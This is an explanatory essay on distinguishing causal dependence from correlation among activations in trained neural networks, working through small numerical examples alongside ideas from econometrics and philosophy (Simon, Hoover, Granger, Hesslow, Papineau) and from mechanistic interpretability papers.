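# Telling causes from correlations inside trained neural networks

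## What separates a causal dependence from a correlation inside a network?

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function that turns numbers encoding a text or an image into other numbers through a very large number of intermediate calculations. In a language model, the final numbers are probabilities for the next word. Researchers can record every intermediate result, and many of these results rise and fall with a property that people can name. For example, a language model that gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" may compute an intermediate result that is high when the subject is plural and low when it is singular. That result is correlated with the probability of "are", but it may not help to produce it, because the word "keys" could raise both by different routes.

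Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, constantly have to distinguish causal dependence from correlation. Most of their criteria come from philosophers, statisticians and economists, who developed them for systems whose mechanisms nobody could inspect.

### How a trained network computes

The basic part of a network is a unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its input. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs on example data are good. After training, the weights are fixed, and the activations depend only on the input.

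Most current language models are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude and so, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the main object of study in mechanistic interpretability. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. At the start the list encodes the token and its place in the text. Each layer then computes two things and adds them to the list:

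stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The running sum is called the residual stream. The transformer's components are attention heads and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, which are small networks of ordinary units). *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes how attention heads draw on the current position and all earlier ones, while an MLP layer uses only the current position. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

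### Structural equations and interventions

Economists describe systems like this with structural equations, in which the quantities on the right produce the variable on the left. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) adds that the equation must still give the right answer when someone sets a variable to a new value and leaves the rest of the model alone. An equation that merely summarises past data may not meet this requirement.

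In a structural model, the values of exogenous variables come from outside the system, and the system's equations determine the values of endogenous variables. *Causality in Economics and Econometrics* (Hoover, 2006) gives the example of a milk market, where the price and quantity of milk are endogenous. The price of the alfalfa that farmers feed their cows and the day's high temperature, which affects demand for ice cream, are exogenous. A structural causal model consists of a set of structural equations and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

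In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) apply the definition directly to a transformer. They treat the input text as exogenous and all activations and the output as endogenous. Intervening on an activation means replacing its equation with a constant, keeping every other equation, and computing the effects forward through the network, though researchers disagree about what a proper intervention must look like. Randomness enters only through the choice of inputs. For networks that draw random numbers as they compute, McGrath and colleagues add exogenous noise variables.

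They also point out that interpretability researchers are in an odd position by the standards of causal research. These researchers know the causal model "with complete certainty", down to the single parameter, can intervene as often as they like, and can read all variables at once, but the variables have no obvious meaning. An economist studying milk prices knows what the variable means and has to guess the equations, whereas an interpretability researcher has the equations and has to guess what a given activation represents.

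### Three kinds of dependence

Claims about what a network "has learned about causes" can refer to any of three kinds of dependence, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Training data reflect dependences among things in the world. For example, fires cause smoke, and texts that mention smoke often go on to mention fire. A network trained on such texts may raise the probability of "fire" after "smoke". The activations for "smoke" then help to cause the output "fire", even though causation runs the other way in the world. McGrath and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that networks form causal models of their training data. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that what a trained model learns about its data may differ from the process that generated them, because the architecture and the course of training also affect what it learns.

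The output also depends on the input. Changing "keys" to "key" changes the more probable verb from "are" to "is". This causal finding is easy to obtain, since the experimenter only has to edit the prompt, but it doesn't show how the effect travels through the network.

The main question here is whether one activation inside the network contributes to a later activation or to the output, and by how much. A system of two equations is enough to show that neither the training data nor the input-output behaviour determines the answer.

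### A worked example: slopes of 3.5 and 2

Let a very small network have two inputs, x1 and x2, which are independent of each other and have mean 0 and variance 1. It has one hidden unit h and one output y:

h = x1 + x2

y = 2h + 3x2

The input x2 reaches the output through both h and the term 3x2. The second route is a bypass path because it goes around h. *Reconsidering Causation* (LeRoy, 2024) uses a pair of equations of the same form. In it, an economist tries to say exactly what must be true of a model for one of its variables to count as a cause of another.

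Suppose a researcher only records h and y over many inputs and fits a straight line. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = 2x1 + 5x2. The covariance of h and y is therefore 2 + 5 = 7, and the variance of h is 1 + 1 = 2, so the slope of the line, covariance divided by variance, is 3.5. If the researcher instead raises h directly by one unit while holding x1 and x2 fixed, y rises by 2.

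The missing 1.5 comes from x2. The two inputs contribute equally to h, so in runs where h is one unit higher, x2 is on average half a unit higher. That half unit adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to y through the bypass path, and the fitted line's slope includes all of it. A confounder is a variable like x2 that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, and reaches the effect by a path that avoids the cause.

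The two slopes also behave differently when the input distribution changes. If x2 has a variance of 4 instead of 1, the fitted slope rises to 4.4 (covariance 22, variance 5). If x2 is held constant, the fitted slope falls to 2. The effect of setting h is 2 in every case. *Applied Causal Inference* expects a structural parameter to stay the same in this way when the distribution of the exogenous variables changes. A correlation between activations, by contrast, depends partly on which prompts the researcher picked.

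We can also regress a cause on its effect. Regressing h on y gives a slope of 7/29, about 0.24, although setting y to any value leaves h unchanged. Hoover observes that each regression has a direction, but that we can't tell from the data alone which direction is right. LeRoy goes further and holds that we learn nothing about the causal relation between two variables by regressing one on the other.

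The usual statistical remedy is to include the confounder, but this requires the researcher to know already that the bypass carries x2 and not x1. A regression of y on both h and x2 returns the correct coefficients, 2 and 3. However, a second network with the same h and the output equation y = 5h − 3x1 also simplifies to y = 2x1 + 5x2. The two networks have the same values of h and y on every input, so no number of recordings can distinguish them. Yet setting h one unit higher raises y by 2 in the first network and by 5 in the second. LeRoy makes the general point about what economists call the reduced form, in which each endogenous variable is a function of exogenous variables only. The reduced form shows which exogenous variables affect each endogenous variable, but it does not show the causal relations among the endogenous variables.

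Transformers have the same problem as the small network. An MLP layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to the same stream, so the layer's input also reaches later components directly. The earlier stream is therefore a likely confounder for any component, because it affects the component's output and also affects the logits by a separate path. That path carries one number in the small network, but thousands of unlabelled numbers at each token position in a language model.

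### Two senses of "exogenous"

x2 causes trouble even though it is exogenous. Exogenous variables are often thought to be safe because the word "exogenous" is ambiguous. Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, complains that this ambiguity has caused "endless confusion" in applied economics.

In the dictionary sense, an exogenous variable comes from outside the system. For their estimates, econometricians also need it to be unrelated to the other influences on the effect. Deaton imagines a researcher who studies whether railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities by using an earthquake that destroyed some of the stations. The earthquake comes from outside the system, since neither poverty nor railways cause earthquakes. But it also makes people poorer in ways other than destroying stations, so comparing cities it hit with cities it did not hit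 would mix those harms into the estimated effect of the railway. Deaton follows the economist James Heckman in calling the dictionary sense "external" and keeping "exogenous" for the stricter one. Much of the literature on causal models instead uses "exogenous" for the dictionary sense, and *Applied Causal Inference* introduces its exogenous variables as both determined outside the model and mutually independent, or at least uncorrelated. It is least confusing to use "exogenous" to mean only that a value comes from outside, and to state the independence condition wherever an argument needs it.

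In the small network, both inputs are exogenous. The influence on y that does not pass through h is 3x2. This term is independent of x1 but not of x2. Because h contains x2, the term is not independent of h either, which is why the fitted slope was wrong.

A real network's prompt is always exogenous in the dictionary sense, because it comes from outside the network. But the parts of an ordinary prompt are correlated before the network computes anything, since a plural subject, for example, tends to appear with words like "these" and "many". LeRoy's theory requires exogenous variables to be independent, and he takes a substantial correlation between two of them as a sign that at least one belongs inside a larger model. An experimenter can instead remove the correlation by constructing the prompts. Pairing "key" and "keys" equally often with "cabinet" and "cabinets" makes the grammatical number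 of the subject independent of that of the noun that follows it.

*Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) points out that a variable that is exogenous in a small system can become endogenous in a larger one. A researcher who studies only the upper half of a network may treat the middle layer's activations as exogenous, though they all depend on the same prompt and so are not independent of one another. Weights are harder to classify. Joshi and colleagues include them, along with inputs and activations, among the things one can intervene on. On LeRoy's account, however, changing a model's constants means comparing two models rather than tracing causes within one, and a trained network's weights are most naturally treated as its constants.

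### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which Joshi and colleagues apply to the insides of language models. When a network chooses a verb to match the subject's grammatical number, a question about association is whether an activation differs, across many sentences, between those where the network favours "are" and those where it favours "is". A question about intervention is whether "is" becomes more likely on average when an experimenter overwrites that activation with its value from a sentence with a singular subject. A counterfactual question is whether, in one particular run on "The keys to the cabinet", the network would have favoured "is" if that activation had taken the singular value.

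The small network gives a different value of y for h = 3 at each level. Among runs where h happens to be 3, the fitted line predicts a y of 10.5. If the experimenter sets h to 3 on every input, y averages 6. In a run where x1 and x2 are both 1, h is 2 and y is 7. If h had been 3 in that run, with x2 still at 1, y would have been 9.

Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next, and Joshi and colleagues suspect that published work often fails to keep the levels separate. In a pilot study, they annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than their methods support. They judged the strength of a claim largely by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", so the figure reflects loose wording at least as much as mistaken belief.

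They are even more pessimistic about counterfactuals, which they regard as mostly out of reach of current methods. This seems too strict for single activations. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes the standard procedure for computing a counterfactual: infer the values of the exogenous variables from what happened, change the chosen variable, and recompute everything downstream. In economics, the first step is usually the hard one. In a network that draws no random numbers, the exogenous variables are the prompt, which the researcher already has, and the recomputation is one more run with one activation overwritten. The pessimism is more justified when the variable is grammatical number itself. No equation in the network defines a variable called "number", so researchers must decide which activations represent it before they can set it to "singular".

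## How can exogenous variables show which way causation runs?

The algebra of an equation alone doesn't show which variable causes which. The small network's output equation, y = 2h + 3x2, can be rearranged as h = (y − 3x2)/2, but reading the second version as a structural equation would wrongly imply that the output helps produce the hidden unit.

Equations with the same solution can imply different causal orders, which Fennell (2005), in *A Philosophical Analysis of Causality in Econometrics*, calls the conceptual equivalence problem. In his example, something outside the market fixes the price of a good, and the quantity that buyers demand depends on the price. Algebra can turn these equations into a pair with the same solution in which the quantity comes first and the price depends on it. The causal order matters to a government that wants people to buy less of a good, because it needs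 to know whether raising the price will work. This is a reason to keep causes in science, despite Bertrand Russell's 1913 argument for replacing them with functional relationships like those in physics.

To recover a direction, we have to add something to the algebra. Most proposals add a fact about exogenous variables.

### Simon's order of solution

The economist Herbert Simon, who later helped to found artificial intelligence research, proposed in 1953 that causal order follows the order in which we can solve the equations. Take a chain that runs from the weather to the wheat crop to the price of wheat, with invented numbers:

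weather = 6

crop = 40 + 10 × weather

price = 500 − 3 × crop

Simon calls a set of equations self-contained when it has as many equations as variables and no subset has more equations than variables. *Causal Mechanism-based Model Construction* (2013) describes Simon's procedure as a loop that finds the smallest self-contained subsets, solves them, substitutes the results into the other equations, and repeats on what is left. Here the smallest self-contained subset is the weather equation, which has only one variable. Substituting 6 for the weather gives a crop of 100, and substituting 100 for the crop gives a price of 200. The causal order is therefore weather, crop, price.

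A variable's direct causes are the variables whose values we had to substitute into its equation. The crop is endogenous in the system as a whole, but we have already solved for it when we reach the price equation, so Simon calls it exogenous relative to that equation. This let him define causal order among endogenous variables too.

The order depends on which equation contains only one variable, not on which variable stands to the left of an equals sign. If we rewrite the price equation as crop = (500 − price)/3, it still contains two unknowns at the start, and we still have to solve it last. But algebra can change which equation contains only one variable. The three equations together imply that price = 200, so we can replace weather = 6 with this equation without changing the solution. Now we have to solve for the price first, then the crop, then the weather, so Simon's procedure makes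 the price of wheat a cause of the harvest and the harvest a cause of the weather.

We know that wheat prices do not determine the weather, but we can't learn this from the three equations, so someone has to specify first which variables are exogenous. Modern versions of the procedure make this step explicit. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021) describes the procedure as a way to order the endogenous variables once we have specified the exogenous ones. In *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020), the exogenous variables are entered before the search for self-contained subsets begins.

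Fennell reports that Simon regarded causal orderings as "simply properties of the scientist's model". Fennell objects that the order in which variables drop out of some equations is not in itself causal. To make it causal, he reads each equation as a mechanism and each coefficient as something that an experimenter or nature can control directly. Accounts that start from a diagram of arrows similarly need a justification for the arrows. LeRoy, whose own criterion concerns when changing an endogenous variable has one definite effect, suspects that economists avoid such diagrams because they wonder where the arrows come from.

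Simon's procedure also leaves some variables unordered. In a market where supply and demand both relate price to quantity, neither equation can be solved without the other, so price and quantity end up in one cluster. An exogenous variable that enters only one of the equations can still separate the two relationships. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) describes how the economist Philip Wright used weather conditions this way in 1928 to estimate demand. If the weather shifts supply but does not affect demand, the resulting pairs of price and quantity all lie on the demand curve. Judging whether this condition holds again requires outside knowledge. In Hoover's example, hot days increase the demand for milk, so temperature would not trace out the demand curve for milk.

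### Hoover's test by separate changes

The wheat equations had no randomness, but most models give each endogenous variable a noise term, an exogenous variable that stands for all the influences the model does not list. Hoover shows that with two variables, the noise terms do not reveal which way causation runs, though we might expect them to be correlated if the model had the direction wrong.

Suppose that rain has a variance of 1 and that

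crop = rain + other influences

where the other influences are independent of the rain and also have a variance of 1. The crop then has a variance of 2, and its covariance with rain is 1. A regression in the wrong direction gives

rain = crop/2 + remainder

and the remainder is uncorrelated with the crop. The reversed system therefore has the same form as the correct one, and when every variable has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution it fits any single set of data equally well.

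Simon proposed looking at what happens when circumstances change, either in an experiment or by accident. Hoover developed this into a test. Each system has three parameters: the variance of the variable that comes first, the slope, and the variance the slope leaves unexplained. In the true causal order, the process behind one variable can change without altering the other variable's parameters. The table shows how two such changes affect all six parameters in the rain example.

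| Parameter | At the start | After the variance of rain rises to 3 | After the variance of other influences rises to 3 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order: variance of rain | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Correct order: slope of crop on rain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct order: unexplained variance of crop | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Reversed order: variance of crop | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Reversed order: slope of rain on crop | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
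| Reversed order: unexplained variance of rain | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Each change alters one parameter of the correct system but all three parameters of the reversed one. If rain becomes more erratic while the slope of crop on rain stays at 1, a researcher has good reason to think that rain affects the crop rather than the reverse.

The test still depends on knowing what changed. The same figures could arise if causation ran from crop to rain and three separate things happened to shift at once, in exactly the right proportions. Hoover therefore combines statistical tests for sudden breaks with historical and institutional evidence about which process was disturbed. In economics, people's expectations complicate the test further. If farmers respond to erratic rain by planting hardier wheat, a change to the rain also changes the slope, so the parameters no longer move separately even in the correct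 system.

### Granger's predictive test

The econometrician Clive Granger defined causation in terms of prediction over time. X Granger-causes Y if information about X up to the present changes the probabilities for Y's next value, even when all other information up to the present is already known. In practice, researchers regress Y on its own past and the past of X, and check whether including X's past improves the prediction. They don't need a theory of how the system works. The economist Christopher Sims used the test in 1972 to argue that changes in the money supply come causally before changes in national income.

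Raising a probability is a symmetrical relation. If smoke makes fire more probable, then fire makes smoke more probable, so the direction in Granger's definition comes entirely from its requirement that the cause come earlier.

Nobody can condition on all past information, so the test also flags variables that predict an effect without causing it. A falling barometer helps predict a storm if we have no other measurement of air pressure, but pushing its needle down does not cause one.

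Real causes can also fail the test. Suppose that raising X by one unit directly raises Y by two units in the same period and directly lowers Y by one unit in the next. Suppose also that half of any increase in X carries over to the next period. An extra unit of X last period then lowers Y by one unit this period through the delayed effect, and raises it by one unit through the half unit of X that carried over. These effects cancel, so past values of X don't help predict Y, even though X affects Y both immediately and after a delay.

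Hoover points out that such balances arise regularly where someone is steering. A helmsman keeping a ship on a straight course through heavy seas moves the rudder to cancel the effect of each wave. An observer who cannot measure the waves will find that the rudder's position does not predict the ship's direction, even though the rudder is keeping the ship straight.

Granger's definition can miss causes in neural networks. In the small network, x1 and x2 together determine h, so once we know both inputs, adding h cannot improve any prediction of y. This means h does not Granger-cause y, even though setting h one unit higher raises y by 2. Likewise, no activation Granger-causes the output in a network that draws no random numbers, because the prompt determines every activation. If we exclude the prompt from the available information, activations do help predict the output, but so do activations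 that have no effect on it.

Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, describes Sims's work as a challenge to the older conclusion that causal inference requires a model. Sims wanted to trace how a shock to one variable spreads to others, but the error terms in his predictive equations were correlated, so a shock to one was partly a shock to another. He removed the correlation by putting the variables in an arbitrary order and attributing the shared part to whichever came first. As Hoover recounts, Leamer and others pointed out that the results depended on the chosen order. Sims accepted this and began to justify the order with economic assumptions, so his challenge didn't entirely succeed. Zellner (1988), in *Causality and Causal Laws in Economics*, judged that two decades of "causality testing" had produced few causal laws, if any.

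### A source of variation that the cause does not share

Correlations can show the direction of causation without using time, provided there is a third variable. Rain and pests both affect the wheat crop, and we assume they are independent of each other. The number of pests is then correlated with the crop but not with the rain. If the crop influenced the rain, pests would also influence the rain through the crop, and we would expect pests and rain to be correlated. Since they are not, the crop must be the effect.

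The philosopher Daniel Hausman based his 1998 analysis of causation on this asymmetry, in which an effect has some source of variation that is independent of its cause. *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau, 2025) restates the idea in terms of correlation. In this version, A causes B if and only if A is correlated with B, everything correlated with A is also correlated with B, and something correlated with B is not correlated with A.

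The definition works for variables that share a common cause. Rain fills rivers and waters wheat, so the river level is correlated with the crop. However, of these two variables, water released from a dam affects only the river level, and pests affect only the crop. Each variable has a source of variation that the other lacks, so neither counts as a cause of the other.

This works only if every quantity has a source of variation that is independent of its other causes. Papineau admits that nothing guarantees such a source always exists. The definition also requires causes to produce correlations, and sometimes they don't.

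### The Faithfulness Condition and Hesslow's pill

Two quantities are causally linked if one causes the other, directly or indirectly, or if they have a common cause. The Faithfulness Condition is the assumption that causally linked quantities are always correlated, so if two quantities are uncorrelated, we can conclude that they are not causally linked. The more general version is that if the correlation between two quantities disappears when we hold other quantities Z fixed, whatever their values, then every causal route between the two passes through Z. We used the condition in the wheat argument when we inferred that the crop does not influence the rain because pests and rain are not correlated.

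The philosopher Germund Hesslow published the best-known counterexample in 1976. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, the formation of blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pill directly causes three extra thromboses per 10,000 women, that pregnancy causes ten extra per 10,000 pregnant women, and that the pill reduces the proportion of women who become pregnant by 30 percentage points. The pill then prevents as many thromboses as it causes, three per 10,000 women, so thrombosis is equally common among women who take the pill and women who don't.

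A researcher who relied on the Faithfulness Condition would make two mistakes here. The first would be to conclude that the pill has nothing to do with thrombosis. The second, which Papineau also works out, would be to infer that thrombosis helps to cause pregnancy. The pill and thrombosis are each correlated with pregnancy but not with each other, which is the pattern of two independent causes of a common effect. Comparing only women who did not become pregnant would expose the error, since in that group the pill users have three more thromboses per 10,000.

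Papineau credits Judea Pearl with an even simpler case. A bell rings whenever two fair coins land the same way up. Each coin helps determine whether the bell rings, but neither coin on its own is correlated with the bell, because the chance of a ring is one half whether that coin shows heads or tails.

Defenders of the condition reply that exact cancellation would be a very unlikely coincidence. This is reasonable in epidemiology, where nobody adjusts the risks of pregnancy to match the risks of the pill, though Papineau warns that an approximate balance may mislead a study of limited size. The defence is much weaker for a ship with a helmsman, because the helmsman steers in order to produce the cancellation. Training also adjusts a neural network's weights towards a goal, so exact or nearly exact cancellation may be less of a coincidence inside a network than in a population of patients.

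### Papineau's thesis

Papineau was one of several philosophers who once hoped to reduce causation to correlation. He now thinks Hesslow's pill case rules this out. If causal structure were only a pattern of correlations, the case would be impossible in principle, but it is merely unlikely.

In his 2025 article he turns from the correlations to the laws that produce them. He argues that X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in a recursive system of deterministic laws with independent noise terms. "Recursive" means that we can list the quantities so that each one depends only on earlier quantities and its own noise term. An "ancestor" is any quantity that feeds into another, directly or through intermediate steps. The pill is an ancestor of thrombosis by two routes, so it counts as a cause even though the effects along those routes cancel.

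The direction of causation is meant to come from the independence of the noise terms. Papineau finds that standard physical explanations of one-way processes in heat and gases also combine deterministic equations with independent microscopic starting conditions. This gives him some reason to expect such systems to be common in nature.

The thesis also explains why some correlations are poor evidence of causation. Papineau's example uses body weight W, anxiety A and hypertension H (high blood pressure), where W and A are independent and both raise H. Among people with the same blood pressure, W and A are negatively correlated, because a heavier person must be less anxious to have the same reading. Selecting people by H makes the noise terms dependent, so Papineau does not expect the correlation to indicate a causal link. The same problem can arise when interpretability researchers analyse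 only the prompts on which a model gave a particular answer.

### Reversing the hypertension example

The example becomes a test of the thesis if we give it numbers. Let W, A and a noise term e be independent, each with a variance of 1, and let

H = W + A + e

so that H has a variance of 3. Rearranging this equation to put H first gives

W = H + (−A − e)

A = H + (−W − e)

where the brackets play the part of noise terms. Both brackets contain −e, so they are correlated, with a coefficient of 1/2. Each of them is also correlated with H. The thesis therefore correctly rejects the rearranged system, and Papineau uses a general version of this rearrangement to show how independence picks out the right order.

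But simple rearrangement is not the only way to put H first. We can also regress each variable on the ones before it, as Hoover did with two variables. The covariance of W and H is 1 and the variance of H is 3, which gives

W = H/3 + u

A = (H − W)/2 + v

In terms of the original quantities, the new noise terms are u = (2W − A − e)/3 and v = (A − e)/2. The covariance of u with H is (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0, and the covariance of v with H is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The covariance of u with v is also zero because the contributions of A and e cancel. If W, A and e are all Gaussian, then H, u and v are jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance makes them fully independent. The reversed equations therefore also form a recursive system with independent noise terms. Taken at face value, the thesis would imply that hypertension is a cause of both weight and anxiety.

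In the reversed system, A depends on W with a coefficient of −1/2, a link that the original lacks. The link is needed because H now influences both W and A, which on its own would give them a covariance of 1/2. The new link contributes −1/2, so W and A are uncorrelated, as they should be. The same kind of exact cancellation occurs in Hesslow's pill. Anyone who accepts the Faithfulness Condition can reject the reversed system because of this cancellation, but Papineau cannot appeal to the condition as part of what causation is, because he holds that it has exceptions.

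The same problem arises with any set of jointly Gaussian variables. Whatever order we list them in, they have a recursive system with independent noise terms, which is why Sims could choose an order arbitrarily and still get uncorrelated shocks. With only two variables, such as rain and crop, the reversed system doesn't even contain a cancellation.

### Papineau's reply, and what else could settle the direction

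Papineau concedes that one can sometimes construct recursive systems with independent noise that run against the real causal order. He replies that these systems are all artificial and that a tighter definition would exclude them. Some are not genuinely lawlike, some cannot be embedded in systems with more quantities, and some ignore the distinction between macroscopic and microscopic quantities. He leaves the details to a forthcoming book.

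The objection about laws fits the reversed hypertension system well, because its coefficients depend on how much each quantity varies in the population. If the variance of anxiety rises from 1 to 2, the coefficient of H in the equation for W falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and the 1/2 in the equation for A becomes 2/3. The equation H = W + A + e does not change. This is Hoover's test again, which a researcher could apply by comparing two populations. However, it relies on the equations being stable rather than on the noise being independent.

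Adding more Gaussian quantities to the set, such as a measure of salt intake, never rules out the reversed order, because the larger set also has a recursive system for every order. Only quantities with some other distribution could rule it out.

The distinction between macroscopic and microscopic does not by itself favor either system. In the reversed system, u is partly made of weight and anxiety, while a noise term should consist of small unlisted influences. But if we start from the reversed system, we can write the original noise term as e = H/3 − u/2 − v, which makes e look like the artificial mixture. To choose between the systems, we would need to know what e consists of, perhaps salt and inherited differences in the kidneys. This is knowledge about the exogenous variables themselves, the same kind that Simon's procedure required about the weather.

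When the noise is not Gaussian, the data alone can be enough to determine the direction of causation. Suppose that W, A and e each take the value +1 or −1 with equal probability, which keeps their variances at 1. The noise terms in the reversed equations are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent. When H is 3, all three quantities are +1 and u is 0. When H is 1, exactly one of them is −1, and u is either 2/3 or −4/3. The spread of u therefore depends on H, so the reversed system fails Papineau's requirement, while the original system still meets it.

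The most direct way to settle the question is to change H itself. If a drug lowers H by 3 units and affects nothing else directly, weight and anxiety will not change under the original system, but both will fall by 1 unit on average under the reversed one. The philosopher James Woodward bases his account of causation on changes of this sort. A doctor would find it hard to be sure that a drug acted only on blood pressure, but someone studying a network can overwrite a single activation and leave every other equation unchanged.

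## Does a network's wiring already settle what causes what?

Economists need tests like Hoover's because they can't look up which way causation runs, as we can in a neural network. The program that runs the small network computes h from the two inputs, then computes y from h and x2. The rearranged equation h = (y − 3x2)/2 holds in every run, but the program never uses it to compute h.

### The computation graph as a causal graph

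A computation graph has a node for every quantity in the program and an arrow from A to B whenever the program uses A directly to compute B. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, regard it as trivial that we can read such a graph as a structural causal model. McGrath and colleagues agree. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a compact version for a network with two hidden layers:

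H1 = f1(X)

H2 = f2(H1)

Y = f3(H2)

Here X is the input, H1 and H2 are the activations of whole layers, and Y is the output. X is the only exogenous variable, and f1, f2 and f3 are the structural equations.

On this reading, the wiring settles the direction of causation. Arrows run from earlier layers to later ones, and in a transformer they also never run from a later token position to an earlier one, because the architecture blocks attention to later positions. Recurrent networks feed some activations back into themselves, which puts loops in the graph, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues remove the loops by giving each time step its own copy of the variables. Simon's procedure needed someone to specify which variables were exogenous and vouch for the equations, whereas here the program determines both the exogenous variables and the equations.

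The accounts differ on which variables are exogenous. McGrath and Asiaee treat the input as exogenous. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat the exogenous variables as causes of the input, and one such variable can influence several parts of it. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours because of what the camera was pointing at. The pixels don't cause one another, since painting over part of the picture wouldn't change the rest. Both accounts lead to the same conclusions about hidden layers, but only the second explains why the parts of an input are correlated.

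### Nearly everything is upstream of everything else

Knowing the direction of every arrow does little to narrow down what causes what. In a network with four layers of 100 units, each layer fully connected to the next, every unit is an ancestor of every unit in all later layers unless some weights are exactly zero. That makes 60,000 pairs of supposed cause and effect. Transformers have the same problem, because the residual stream connects all their components.

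Removing a layer can affect some later layers much more than others, even though the graph has a path to all of them. McGrath and colleagues removed single attention layers from a language model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. They then measured how much each later layer added directly to the logit of the model's preferred token. In their example runs, one later attention layer partly compensated for the loss, and the contributions of many MLP layers shrank. The other attention layers contributed almost exactly what they had before. McGrath and colleagues add that these layers might still have been using information from the removed layer, if the compensating layer supplied a replacement.

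A yes-or-no definition of causal relevance doesn't separate the important arrows from the rest. *Null importance* (2026) counts an input feature as causally relevant if at least two of its settings lead to different distributions of the outcome. If we applied this definition to activations, nearly every unit would count as relevant, because one pair of extreme values is enough.

A useful causal claim must specify how large an effect is, on which inputs and under which edits. Asiaee therefore defines each claim as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. In one kind of test, the experimenter picks units at random and replaces their activations with those from another input. Using a replacement probability of 0.1 per unit tests a much milder claim than using 0.5, even though the network and the explanation are the same. The wiring doesn't determine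 which distributions a researcher should use.

### Hidden units have no noise terms

The wheat crop depended on rain and also on pests, which had nothing to do with the rain. A hidden unit has no such independent influence. Asiaee notes that the network contains no randomness of its own, so all variation in its activations comes from the input. As a result, most of the tests that work on recorded data fail here.

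Papineau's thesis, for instance, was that causes come before effects in a recursive system with independent noise terms. The small network is such a system:

h = x1 + x2

y = 2h + 3x2

But so is a version that puts the output first:

y = 2x1 + 5x2

h = (y − 3x2)/2

The only random terms in either version are x1 and x2, which are independent, so both versions meet the requirement. The reversed hypertension equations met it only when the variables were Gaussian, but both versions here meet it for any distribution of the inputs. If only the variance of the inputs changes, Hoover's test doesn't reject either version, because none of the coefficients depends on that variance. We know the second version is wrong only because we have seen the program.

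Tests that hold other variables fixed do even worse. If we hold H1 fixed in Asiaee's network, H2 and Y can each take only one value. Constants can't be correlated, so under the Faithfulness Condition we would wrongly conclude that H2 affects Y only through H1. H1 comes before H2, and the program computes Y directly from H2.

Some methods for discovering causal graphs, such as the PC algorithm, delete the link between two variables if holding some set of others fixed makes them independent. If we ran such a method on perfect recordings from this network, it would delete every link to the output Y, so Y would appear to have no causes. Holding X fixed would remove the links from H1 and H2, and holding H1 fixed would remove the link from X. Granger's test fails on networks for the same reason.

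When variables have no noise of their own, the Faithfulness Condition fails because of how the system is built. The condition is usually defended on the grounds that it fails only by coincidence. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, repeat the mathematical version of this defence, that the distributions violating the condition make up a vanishingly small share of those a graph allows. But their equations give every variable its own noise, so this argument does not cover systems without it.

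A researcher could restore the missing noise by adding a small random number to every activation. But that is itself an intervention on the network, and recordings of the result might still not reveal what causes what. Olko and colleagues generated data from 90 random causal systems of five variables, whose equations were small neural networks with added noise. They then used networks of the same kind to score every possible graph. With 8,000 samples per system, they recovered the right structure in 35 of the 90 cases. Setting one activation and watching what changes is a much easier way to learn the direction of causation.

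### A unit that computes "exactly one of two"

Even perfect interventions can miss a cause if we look only at averages. Let x1 and x2 be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the network output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. A network can compute it with one hidden unit, which is active only when both inputs are 1:

h = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

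y = x1 + x2 − 2h

Like each coin that controlled Pearl's bell, x1 on its own is uncorrelated with y, but changing x1 changes y in every run.

Now suppose an experimenter sets x1 to 1 on all inputs, and then to 0 on all inputs. The output averages 1/2 both times. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measure an input's average causal effect by setting the input to a value and comparing the average output with a baseline. Here that effect is zero. By the definition in *Null importance*, x1 is causally irrelevant, because the output has the same distribution whether x1 is 0 or 1. To find the effect, the experimenter has to compare individual runs or hold x2 fixed, because raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises y by 1 when x2 is 0 and lowers it by 1 when x2 is 1.

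Chattopadhyay and colleagues average so that an input's score doesn't depend on the particular values of the other inputs. They consider the function y = ab and a popular attribution method called integrated gradients, which compares each input with a baseline, here a = b = 2. When a = 3, the method scores a at about 3.5 if b = 5 and about 51 if b = 100. They call this misleading, since a has the same value and baseline in both cases. Averaging over b gives one score for each value of a. In the XOR network, though, x1 has two opposite effects, and a single score can't express both.

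The average effect of zero also depends on x2 being 1 in exactly half of cases. If x2 is 1 in 40% of cases, raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the average of y from 0.4 to 0.6. If x2 is 1 in 60% of cases, the same change lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.4. The wiring is the same in both cases, so a researcher's choice of prompts may determine the sign of the average effect.

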